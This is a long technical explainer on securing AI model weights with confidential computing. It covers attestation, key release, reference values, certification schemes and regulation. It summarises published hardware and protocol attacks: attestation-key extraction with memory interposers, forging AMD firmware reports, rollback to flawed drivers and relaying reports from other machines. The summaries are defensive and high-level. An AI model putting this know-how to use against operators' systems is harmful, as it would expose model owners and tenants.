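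An ordinary host usually records what it booted in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that receives hashes of the firmware, boot loader and kernel. An operator can use this record to check which hypervisor the host started. For a confidential virtual machine, the processor instead measures the guest's initial contents. The processor's report also gives the version of its own firmware. It doesn't cover the hypervisor, which the design treats as hostile, so a tenant with a valid report may still not know which hypervisor is running.

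### How a measurement register works

A TPM register holds a single hash, and software can't write a value of its choice into it. Software can only extend the register, which joins (‖) the new measurement to the old value and hashes the result:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Real registers use a hash function such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses a simpler function, H, which multiplies the register's old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0, and the machine loads a kernel, a GPU driver and an inference server.

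| After measuring | With the approved driver (568) | With a changed driver (571) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (214) | 214 | 214 |
| GPU driver | 486 | 489 |
| Inference server (305) | 287 | 398 |

The inference server is the same in both columns, but the changed driver still alters the final value. The driver can't prevent this, because the machine measures each component before starting it. The final value also depends on the order in which components load, so loading the approved driver before the kernel would give 815.

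With this toy function, an intruder could get back to 287 by loading something with the measurement 561. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *What does Remote Attestation buy you* adds that a TPM uses different registers for different boot components, so a verifier can often tell roughly where a change occurred.

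### One key release from start to finish

Suppose a model owner rents a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The weights are on its disk in encrypted form, and a key broker, a service that the owner trusts, holds the decryption key. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe one system of this kind, and *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes another. Details vary, but a release can work as follows:

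1. The guest starts and asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The guest creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
3. The guest passes the nonce to the GPU, which signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements. It signs with a key that it made at start-up, and an identity key built into the chip vouches for that key.
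4. The guest asks the processor for a report of its own measurements. It has the processor include a hash of the nonce, the temporary public key and the GPU's report. Protected Intel software signs the result, which Intel calls a quote.
5. A verifier follows the chain of certificates from each signing key to Intel's or NVIDIA's root key. It also checks that neither company has revoked a certificate in the chain.
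6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the expected measurements of approved software.
7. The broker applies the owner's policy. It might require that the GPU's protected mode is on, that debugging is off and that the driver is recent enough.
8. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the guest with the private key can read it.
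9. The guest decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over their encrypted connection.

Including the GPU's report in the processor's quote ties the two devices together. Otherwise an operator could pair a protected guest's report with one from a GPU in another server.

Kubernetes, the usual system for managing containers, lets its administrators open a command line in a running container, even one inside a confidential virtual machine. If the whole virtual machine has access to the model's key, so does the administrator. Schambach and colleagues' system therefore also measures the individual training or inference program and gives the key only to that program. It turns off the kernel features that copy a program's memory to a file, too.

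### Who supplies the reference values

| What the operator or tenant measures | Usual source of the reference value |
|---|---|
| Processor firmware | Intel or AMD |
| Guest image, including its kernel and GPU kernel module | Whoever built the image: the tenant, the model owner or the cloud provider |
| GPU boot firmware | NVIDIA |
| GPU "driver" measurements | NVIDIA |
| Host firmware and hypervisor | Usually the operator, from a machine it believes to be clean |

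The GPU driver appears in two rows because "driver" can mean the kernel module in the guest's memory or the firmware it loads onto the card. In a question on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer explains that the driver requests the signed measurements from the GSP. The GSP can attest to the firmware, but it is in a poor position to attest to the kernel module. A verifier that relies only on the GPU's report could miss an altered module, so it also needs the guest's measurements.

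NVIDIA generates its reference values when it builds its driver and boot firmware, and distributes them through its own cloud service. It may also perform the check. Intel documents an arrangement in which Intel checks the processor and NVIDIA checks the GPU.

When one company supplies both the code and the reference value, a match shows that the card is running what the company released, but not that the release is safe, because a tampered build would produce a matching reference value too.

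*On Attestation Dilution* (Castes, 2026) proposes counting how many of the hashes in a report a user can't verify. If a report has ten hashes and seven refer to closed firmware, its dilution is seven. The count is crude because it treats a tiny boot program and a large resource manager alike, but it would let a buyer compare two systems whose reports both pass.

Customers who use AWS's Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines for sensitive work, depend even more on one company. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* points out that AWS owns both the machines and the key that signs the reports. A cloud provider that uses Intel's processors can't sign such reports itself, although Intel could.

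A customer who builds the enclave image may still depend on AWS's binaries. Trail of Bits built two start-up components itself and compared them with copies from an AWS server and from AWS's public repository. For each component, all three copies had different hashes. The differences may well have been harmless, but a customer who calculates a reference value from an image containing AWS's binaries is approving code whose source they haven't confirmed. According to Wilson, AWS extended attestation from enclaves to ordinary rented machines in 2025.

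### Flawed and outdated versions

A guest running an NVIDIA driver with the integer overflow from the January 2026 bulletin would pass every comparison unless NVIDIA withdrew that driver's reference value. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of a GPU check, including whether the nonce and measurements match and which driver version is present. The broker's policy has to reject the flawed version by number. The operator can use attestation to find the servers that still need the update.

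Policies can be slow to change. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, researchers found in 2022 that vulnerable Intel platforms were still marked as trusted months after the flaws became public. The blog also describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from protected Intel guests by watching how they used the processor's cache. The attack did not break any encryption, and the guests' measured software could have been exactly what the owner approved.

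An old version left on the approved list creates a similar problem. Suppose an operator approves releases 1 to 5 of a driver and then learns that release 2 has an escape flaw. As long as release 2 is on the list, an attacker who controls a host can carry out a rollback attack: start that release, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Removing release 2 from the list stops the attack but also shuts out legitimate servers that still run it.

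For processor firmware, AMD tried to make old versions unable to impersonate new ones. Each chip has a secret root value, and the processor derives a different secret for each firmware version by hashing downwards from version 255:

S₂₅₅ = root, and Sₙ₋₁ = H(Sₙ)

The processor gives version 7 of the firmware only S₇, which determines the key that signs its reports. An attacker who breaks version 7 can calculate S₆ and lower values, but would have to reverse the hash to find S₈. A verifier that requires version 8 should therefore be safe from someone who has broken version 7. (The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware.)

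The scheme depends on the root staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, and found that AMD had protected the stored root against reading but not modification. With the root, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but it does not require opening the server.

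AMD published a security brief about the initial flaw in May 2026. It told Shen and Qin that its internal expert saw no need to act on the extraction of the root, because the attack depended on the flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This reply doesn't help tenants, because AMD can't change the faulty boot code in existing chips, and its 2021 remedy relied on attestation to reveal outdated firmware, which the new attack defeats. A model owner who doesn't trust the host has good reason to refuse keys to Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report. Shen and Qin didn't demonstrate the attack on later generations.

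### Code that changes after the measurement

A launch measurement describes the guest as it was at startup. If an attacker later exploits the guest's kernel and alters the GPU driver in memory, the measurement stays the same. Requesting a new report won't reveal the alteration, because the processor will sign the same measurement with a new nonce.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes launch attestation as limiting for full virtual machines, which load kernels, drivers and programs while running. The guest can measure each new module before loading it and extend a register with the measurement. This records modules loaded through the normal process, but not an attacker's direct changes to memory.

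It is safer to remove software that an attacker could use. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that designers of private AI services often use a system image with no command line, remote login or package manager. The GPU driver has to stay, so any flaws in it remain.

Some code is also never measured. In one 2025 attack that Shen and Qin cite, a hostile host put code into hardware-description tables, which the guest's kernel reads at start-up but the launch measurement leaves out. Meta's Private Processing had the same weakness because its measurement left out a settings file. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a measurement covers as well as whether it matches the expected value.

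### A genuine report from another machine

A server can also pass a check by presenting another machine's report. Suppose an attacker's unprotected server receives the broker's nonce and forwards it to a protected guest elsewhere. The guest returns a genuine, fresh report, and the attacker passes it to the broker. The blogger mjg59 describes the same problem with TPMs, where a valid signature doesn't prove that the chip belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection.

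The nonce doesn't protect against a relayed report, because the report really is new. The report has to identify the endpoint that will receive the secret, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains. In the key release above, the temporary public key identifies that endpoint. The attacker can still relay the report, but the broker encrypts the model's key for the genuine guest, so the attacker can't read it.

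### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacks targeted SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX, and SGX. SGX is an older Intel feature that protects individual programs and also helps sign TDX reports.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and a device costing under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX's protected memory, including attestation keys, and the protection of SEV-SNP |
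| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of SGX's protected memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, control of its operating system, and equipment costing under $1,000 | Attestation for SGX and TDX, and secrecy of signing keys inside a SEV-SNP guest |

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) estimates that the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap cost $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, also gives its cost. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relays an account that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

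The interposers had access only to encrypted data, but the processors encrypted a given value at a given address the same way each time. The WireTap and TEE.fail researchers could therefore recognise repeated values and work back to a secret. Battering RAM instead redirected memory accesses. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel adopted the simpler encryption to expand SGX's protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

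Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one server's memory, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and sign false reports about any software on any machine. Locking the data centre that holds the model owner's servers doesn't prevent this if the key broker accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. They had forged the processor's quote that should have tied the GPU to the guest.

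The chip makers replied that physical attacks were outside what they had promised to stop. Intel said this about WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a 2021 publication that stated the limit, and it did not plan to issue a CVE. It recommended using an integrity mode on newer processors to defend against attacks like Battering RAM. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them a microcode update couldn't change the encryption hardware.

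Intel's position is consistent with what it published, but many customers use these features because they don't trust the operator. The risk depends on who can reach the server. In a large cloud company's guarded building, the attacker would probably have to be an employee. Some networks accept computers from anyone who presents a valid report, so an attacker there may own the machine.

Since the disclosure of TEE.fail, several such networks have begun checking where a processor is or accepting only listed processors. Intel also says owners can identify their platforms by certificate. In the key release, step 7 would then also require the processor to be on the model owner's list, so a key stolen from an unlisted chip would be useless. The rule doesn't help if someone tampers with a listed chip, and the 2026 attack lets them do that to Milan processors without entering the building.

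### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Someone who sends a private question to an AI service didn't build the server's image, so they have no reference value for it. If the company supplied the value privately, it could give one person a different value and send that person's requests to an altered server. Gloria Z calls protection against this "non-targetability". A public log of released images is one way to provide it.

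Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's device. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log. Apple also provides a virtual research environment where outsiders can run the software and check Apple's claims.

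Suppose a government orders Apple to route one journalist's requests to a server with a backdoor. The altered software image has a new measurement, so the journalist's phone will refuse to send them there unless Apple adds that measurement to the log. If Apple adds it, researchers can see that a new build exists, obtain the image and look for the backdoor.

This works only if everyone sees the same log. Logs of this kind usually hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes the final hash, so people can compare final hashes to detect whether they received different logs. A device needs only about 20 hashes to verify that a log of a million entries contains a particular build.

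The log shows that every user's server runs a build from the same public list. Two users may still get different builds if the list contains several, and publishing a build doesn't mean anyone has reviewed it. Users also depend on Apple, which makes the phone, the server's chip and the image. As Gloria Z points out, whoever can certify hardware keys can produce a valid report for any measurement, even without the chip. If Apple certified a key for a false server, that server could claim a measurement already in the log, and nobody could detect this from the log.

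The same method could cover hypervisors and drivers. If a vendor logged every signed release, an operator could refuse any release missing from the log, which would make it harder to send one customer a special version.

### The missing reference values for server firmware

An operator that wants to check its hosts needs to know what their measurements should be. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* argues that few operators do, because no public database of good TPM values exists. A fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three start-up disk images has

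3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72

valid combinations for one server model, and 360 for five models. Admitting a fifth kernel would add 18 more per model. Identical servers may also load drivers in a different order, which changes the final value just as it did in the toy example. Some manufacturers record data in undocumented formats, and most don't publish reference values, although standard formats exist.

The blog's author has deployed these systems and worked on related ones at Google. Unmitigated Risk also supports the complaint with a 2025 IDC survey in which 84% of respondents named checking attestation as their main difficulty with confidential computing.

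Operators can check each component separately instead of matching final values. The machine keeps an event log of each measurement, and a verifier can recalculate the register from that log. If the result matches the signed value, nobody has altered the recorded hashes. Operators then need to approve only one new hash for a fifth kernel, instead of 18 new combinations. However, the hashes don't cover the log's descriptions of events, so an intruder can relabel an entry. A verifier also still can't interpret a hash that the manufacturer hasn't explained.

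Operators can also record values from a machine they believe is clean and sign them as a baseline. This is practical, but if that machine was already compromised, checks against the baseline will pass the compromised software. The problem is smaller for a confidential guest or enclave whose owner builds one fixed image, because the measurement is much easier to predict.

NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPU drivers and boot firmware, network cards and switches through a public service documented by the IETF, the internet standards body. An operator can therefore check much of an AI server's NVIDIA hardware against vendor values, but must still work out the correct values for the mainboard's firmware on its own. That firmware starts before the hypervisor and can alter it, so a valid report from a tenant's confidential guest doesn't show whether the operator's own host is sound.

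## Standards, certificates and legal requirements

Customers, auditors and regulators rarely examine a hypervisor or driver themselves. They usually ask for a document, which may be a standard the operator follows, a certificate for a product it uses, or a declaration the law requires from the seller. The table compares one important example of each.

| | Standard: NIST SP 800-53 | Certificate: Common Criteria | Law: EU Cyber Resilience Act |
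|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The operator | The vendor, if it wants the certificate | The manufacturer |
| What someone checks | Whether the operator carries out the controls it selected | Whether one configuration of a product meets a written list of requirements | Whether the product, and the maker's handling of flaws, meet the Act's requirements |
| Who checks | The operator, or an assessor it appoints | A licensed laboratory, supervised by a government body | The manufacturer or, for some products, an independent body |
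| Which version | Whatever the operator is running | The release and hardware that the certificate names | Products sold in the EU from 11 December 2027, with their security updates |

### The NIST controls that bear on admission

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements. Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Several controls apply directly to a new hypervisor or driver release:

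- SA-11, developer testing. The operator requires the developer to plan and carry out security tests, keep evidence of the results and fix the flaws. NIST mentions code review and fuzzing as possible methods but does not insist on either.
- SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance. The operator assesses a component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it. This is the closest match to an admission decision because it applies again at each update.
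- SR-6, supplier review. The operator examines the supplier's own practices, including any foreign ownership or control.
- CM-14, signed components. The operator blocks the installation of components that lack a signature from a certificate it has approved.
- SI-7(15), code authentication. The operator uses cryptography to authenticate software or firmware before installing it.
- CM-7(5), authorised software. The operator blocks every program except those on its list. NIST suggests that the list can go down to the level of individual drivers and kernel functions.

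Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-7(15) applies only to the components the operator names, so an operator that lists its hypervisor but not its GPU firmware can still report the control as implemented.

NIST also groups controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. SI-7(15) is only in the high baseline, and CM-14 and SR-5(2) are in none. An operator can therefore meet the moderate baseline without adopting any of the three. A customer learns more from the list of selected controls, with the blanks filled in, than from the name of the baseline.

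NIST covers hypervisors in a separate document, SP 800-125A, which it last revised in 2018. The document divides a hypervisor's work into five functions: isolating virtual machines, controlling their access to devices, handling guest instructions that need special treatment, managing virtual machines from creation to deletion, and administering the hypervisor itself. It describes threats and recommends safeguards for each function. It recommends hardware that can measure the hypervisor at launch, with a process for attesting to the result. It also recommends processors that translate guests' memory addresses in hardware, which would have kept an ordinary guest from reaching the shadow-table code behind Januscape.

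This guidance is useful for configuring a host, but an operator could have followed all of it and still been exposed to PwnEscape, because none of the recommendations would reveal a missing check in the kernel's networking code.

### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay adapts the general catalogue to a particular kind of system by choosing controls, filling in their blanks and adding explanations. NIST began work on overlays for AI in 2025. In January 2026 it circulated an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when machinery will fail.

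In that outline, NIST (2026) extends two controls to the infrastructure that the model runs on. An operator's record of its approved configuration should include "infrastructure components" as well as the AI software, and its analysis of proposed changes should include the infrastructure and platform. A new GPU driver would presumably fall under both controls, but the outline doesn't mention drivers or hypervisors.

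The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, so an operator following both documents would not be told to check signatures before installation unless the final overlay adds that control. NIST's list of further candidates includes the general control on software and firmware integrity, as well as controls on provenance, process isolation and "formal correspondence". The last would require a developer to show that its code matches a formal specification. This would be an unusually demanding requirement for a GPU driver, though NIST has not yet written guidance on how it would apply.

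NIST planned to publish a full draft by June 2026. As of 20 October, the project's renamed web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as its latest document. NIST says the overlays are optional. For now, operators have to work out for themselves how the general controls apply to accelerators.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which starts from the attacker instead of a list of controls. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimated how feasible each was. They then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

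| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
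| SL5 | The most capable state institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A security level describes a whole organisation, including its buildings and staff, so a vendor cannot meaningfully sell an "SL4 hypervisor". The dollar figures may also need revising as AI models make flaws cheaper to find. The PwnEscape team spent no more on its main model than an SL1 amateur could afford, although the researchers had more skill and time than such an amateur would.

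### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 a task force of security specialists published a preliminary draft of a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is voluntary and is written as an overlay on SP 800-53. Version 0.1 has 43 controls, chosen because they take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and influencing chip design. Later versions will add most of the ordinary controls for high-security systems.

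Under the standard, an AI developer keeps its most valuable model weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside. The operator blocks all code in an enclave by default and allows individual programs only after they pass testing suited to the threat of a nation-state attack and are then cryptographically signed. Engineers can't work interactively in an enclave, so they have to finish and sign their code elsewhere. Outside the enclaves, AI models can run experimental code that people haven't fully reviewed, in confined environments with few privileges.

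The draft makes four main demands on accelerators in an enclave:

- They accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker controls the host.
- They prevent the host from reading protected memory, using settings that the accelerator controls.
- They check signatures on all the code they run, including the small routines that make up a workload.
- They encrypt traffic to other accelerators and can attest to what they are running.

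Before accepting a delivery, the operator tests a sample of the accelerators to confirm that these protections work. For example, it tries to load unsigned firmware and to read protected memory from the host.

The order in which the routines run also matters, as it does with the Ascend chips. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the firmware check the order, or combining routines into larger ones that the operator has verified cannot leak data.

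Current products don't meet all these demands. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment on the host's processor and aren't controlled by the GPU. They list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. An operator can't add the missing features with a driver update, because the manufacturer has to design them into the chip.

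### Whether SL5 requires source review

Version 0.1 does not require anyone to review a vendor's source code. It reprints NIST's discussion of SA-11, which mentions source review as one technique developers can use. The draft's own addition to that control calls for counterfeit checks, verification of components' origins, examination of configuration settings and physical inspection. These mainly test hardware and would not find a missing length check in a driver.

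Thiergart and colleagues say that future revisions will map the standard to existing government requirements and that many other controls are necessary, but they do not say that a later version will add source review. The phrase "testing and evaluation appropriate to the nation-state threat model" could reasonably be read as requiring a review of the source code of a driver with access to the weights, but an operator that tested only the binary could also claim to comply.

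The firmware rule increases the operator's dependence on the manufacturer. It keeps out intruders' firmware, but it also prevents an operator from loading a copy it has built from source code it reviewed. Outside review would be most useful for firmware because, according to the draft, it implements the chip's other protections.

The standard also limits what a backdoor in the firmware could achieve. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave, and the draft lets the operator set the cap. At 100 kB per second, for example, copying out 1 TB of weights would take about 116 days, even if the attacker used all the permitted bandwidth and nobody noticed. The cap works even if the GPU driver, hypervisor and firmware are all malicious. However, it doesn't prevent them from corrupting a training run, and an encryption key or a short description of a new algorithm would get out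 in less than a second.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating the security of products. An evaluation of a hypervisor uses three main concepts:

- The protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product. Buyers' governments often help to write it, so that they can compare products from different vendors.
- The security target is the vendor's document for one product. It identifies the exact release, the profile it claims to meet and how the product meets each requirement.
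- The evaluated configuration is the combination of software, hardware and settings to which the result applies.

For example, Broadcom sponsored the evaluation of its hypervisor, VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e, and the laboratory atsec carried it out under NIAP, the US government's validation body. Vandersmissen, Sikkema and Barton (2025) warn readers of the test report, *VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e Assurance Activity Report*, not to use it to claim certification or government approval; the certificate is a separate document.

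The profile includes requirements that matter to any tenant. In its security target, VMware states that ESXi clears memory before giving it to a guest, checks the values that guests send to virtual devices and verifies the signatures on updates. A laboratory can test these functions, so a buyer can reasonably treat a successful evaluation as evidence that they exist. But evaluations against profiles of this kind normally include only a basic search for vulnerabilities, starting from public reports. They are much less thorough than the months of source review that Google did with Intel and AMD.

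The evaluated configuration is also narrow: ESXi on one model of Dell server with one model of Intel processor. Other Intel processors require a separate argument that they are equivalent. The evaluation does not cover AMD processors, the vCenter software that companies commonly use to manage many ESXi hosts, or the vMotion feature that moves running guests between hosts.

For AI workloads, the most important exclusion is PCI pass-through, including vGPU, which VMware says guests must never use in the evaluated configuration. The evaluation also excludes third-party software packages, and NVIDIA supplies its vGPU manager for ESXi as one. An operator that gives a guest a GPU through pass-through or vGPU has therefore left the evaluated configuration, even if it runs the evaluated release on the evaluated Dell server. The certificate is still some evidence about how ESXi manages ordinary memory,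 but not about the IOMMU settings for a GPU, the vGPU manager, or whether one tenant's weights remain on the card when the next tenant uses it.

The exclusions are public, but they appear on the tenth page of the security target, so someone who reads only "ESXi is Common Criteria certified" would not learn about them.

### The VAX security kernel

In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation tried to build a hypervisor that would earn an A1, the highest rating on the US government's security scale, which started at D. An A1 system needed a formal specification of its design, evidence that the code matched the specification, a search for hidden channels between users, and strict control over every change.

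Digital's VAX security kernel divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines. Karger, Zurko and colleagues designed its hardware, microcode and software to meet A1 requirements while still running Digital's two standard operating systems, as they describe in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. The kernel worked well enough for the developers to do much of their work inside its virtual machines. Customers began testing it in 1989, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 and never sold it.

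People sometimes cite the project, with some justification, as proof that high assurance is too slow for commercial software. Development took most of a decade, during which computers and customers' expectations changed. The kernel also contained its own device drivers, so supporting a new device meant changing the code under evaluation. When the kernel was ready for testing, it lacked support for Ethernet, which many customers had come to expect.

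But the usual accounts of the cancellation also mention weak demand and US restrictions on exporting A1 systems. A faster evaluation process would not have lifted the export restrictions or created customers willing to pay for the extra security. Because the cancellation has several plausible causes, this one case can't show how much the demands of A1 contributed to it.

AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine leaves out device drivers, so AWS can add support for a new device without changing most of the code it has proved. AWS also doesn't have to persuade customers to buy the engine separately. The engine's release is evidence that high-assurance work can sometimes keep up with a product. It doesn't show that outside evaluation can keep up, because AWS maintains the proof itself.

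*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes layering and minimisation among the project's main lessons. Both support putting the GPU driver code that isolates tenants' memory in a separate component, because many driver releases could then leave the code that needs high assurance unchanged.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to makers of hardware and software sold there. Unlike the standards above, it gives them legal duties whether or not their customers ask for compliance.

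Its first major duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, then send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, including older hypervisors and drivers that operators still run.

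This reporting duty should give operators earlier warning, but it applies only once the manufacturer finds out. If attackers did use the ESXi flaws for a year before Broadcom knew of them, a reporting duty would not have alerted operators during that year.

The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Products already on the market before that date are exempt unless the manufacturer later changes them substantially. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

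Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products. The Act has stricter rules for "important" products, which it divides into classes I and II. The European Union's *Annex III Important products with digital elements* lists hypervisors and container runtime systems in class II, the stricter of the two. According to Bauer Group's *Product Lists (Annex III & IV)*, a manufacturer in that class can choose to have an independent body assess either the product's design and a sample or the manufacturer's quality system.

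The Act doesn't require outside assessment of every hypervisor. The maker of an open-source hypervisor can assess its own product if it publishes the technical documentation, which could apply to some products based on KVM. A cloud company that writes a hypervisor for its own servers and never sells it probably isn't placing a product on the market. AWS's Nitro hypervisor would then fall outside the Act, although other EU rules apply to cloud services. The requirement therefore affects a product like ESXi more than it affects the hypervisors on many rented AI servers.

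### How the Act treats accelerator drivers

The Act's lists of important products do not include accelerator drivers, so a driver sold as a separate product would normally fall into the default category, in which the manufacturer assesses its own product.

Many drivers will reach customers as part of a larger product. The European Union (2024) explains in the Act's introduction that a product's class depends on its core function. Firewalls need outside assessment, for example, but containing a firewall doesn't by itself subject a product to that requirement. By the same logic, a Linux distribution that includes a GPU driver is still an operating system, which is in class I. A driver supplied with a GPU might count as part of the GPU. Class I also includes some chips with security functions, so a GPU with a confidential mode might belong there, but the Act doesn't name such GPUs.

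*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* gives technical descriptions of the categories, but borderline cases will remain. For example, the core function of NVIDIA's vGPU manager is arguably to share a GPU rather than to run operating systems. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit extends a container runtime, and it isn't obvious whether that makes it one.

The classification poorly reflects how much damage these components can do. A flaw in a container host's GPU driver can be as serious as one in a hypervisor, yet the driver's manufacturer could assess its own product, while the maker of a closed-source hypervisor needs an outside body to do so. An operator in the EU that wants independent evidence about a driver will probably still have to ask for it in a contract or look for a review under a programme such as S.A.F.E.

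### Certificates that lag behind the code

Vendors keep releasing software while an evaluation is under way. The first draft of VMware's security target dates from 15 May 2024 and the final version from 19 May 2025. Eight weeks later, on 15 July 2025, Broadcom published an advisory for several ESXi flaws. One, an integer overflow in a virtual network card that Broadcom rated 9.3 out of 10, let an administrator inside a guest run code on the host. The fix for that release line was in Update 3f, so an operator who installed it was no longer running the exact release that atsec had evaluated.

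A certificate can remain valid long after an operator has replaced the release it covers. The sec-certs database lists the certificate for ESXi 7.0 Update 3d as valid from September 2022 to September 2024. If a vendor publishes a security update every two months and an operator installs each one promptly, the operator runs the certified release for only about two of the certificate's 24 months.

A small update rarely removes a basic function such as clearing memory between guests, so an evaluation of Update 3e is still decent evidence that Update 3f has that function. The evaluation is much weaker evidence that either release is free of exploitable mistakes, and was weak evidence of that from the start. Critics conclude that certificates are worthless or even harmful, because a strict buyer may insist on the evaluated release and refuse a later fix, which is a real harm if the contract is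 that rigid.

Common Criteria reduces the delay in certifying new releases through a process called assurance continuity. The vendor describes what changed and explains how the changes affect security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new release without a full evaluation. A major change requires new testing, though the laboratory can reuse earlier work.

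This is far quicker, but it depends on someone recognising which changes matter. The developers who wrote the KVM security patch behind CVE-2026-99312 could have honestly described it as a small improvement. The size of a change is also a poor guide, since the fix for Januscape was one line.

Another answer is to certify the process that produces the software. The Cyber Resilience Act allows this for hypervisors through an assessment of the manufacturer's quality system, and the EU's Common Criteria scheme lets vendors include their patching procedure in an evaluation. ESXi's security target already covers a small part of the process, namely how Broadcom receives flaw reports and releases updates.

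A certificate for a vendor's development process covers an urgent fix on the day it is released, which no certificate for an individual release can do. But it gives the buyer less specific evidence. Suppose a vendor's programmers make 40 serious mistakes a year and its process catches 95% of them before release. On average, two a year will still reach customers, and the certificate won't identify which releases contain them.

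## Deciding whether to admit a component, and when to decide again

A certificate or audit report can support the decision to install a release, but the operator still has to make that decision for its own machines. The operator has to state which version it is approving, for what role, which attackers it is guarding against, and when the approval ends. If it approves a driver for use inside its own guests, that approval does not cover the vGPU manager from the same release.

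### The steps of a decision

An operator can work through a decision in six steps:

1. State the property to protect and the attackers to protect it from. "Secure" is too vague to test, but an operator can compare "no tenant can read another tenant's memory" with evidence.
2. List the hardware and software whose failure would break that property.
3. For each item, write down what the operator relies on it to do and what evidence there is that it does.
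4. Record the gaps, including evidence that covers only an older release or a different configuration.
5. Admit the component, admit it with conditions, or refuse it. Someone has to be able to check each condition, as they can with "nested virtualisation is off".
6. Name the person who accepts the remaining risk, and set the date on which the approval ends.

The person named in step 6 should have authority over whatever the operator could lose. The head of infrastructure can accept a risk of downtime, but whoever is responsible for a model should decide whether to accept a risk to its weights.

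### What the parties agree on

If the model, the machines and the data belong to different companies, each company makes only part of the decision. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the platform operator responsible for host firmware, KVM and QEMU, and for assigning GPUs to guests. The model owner defines the approved measurements, a key-release authority keeps the reference values, and the company that supplies the data accepts the business risk.

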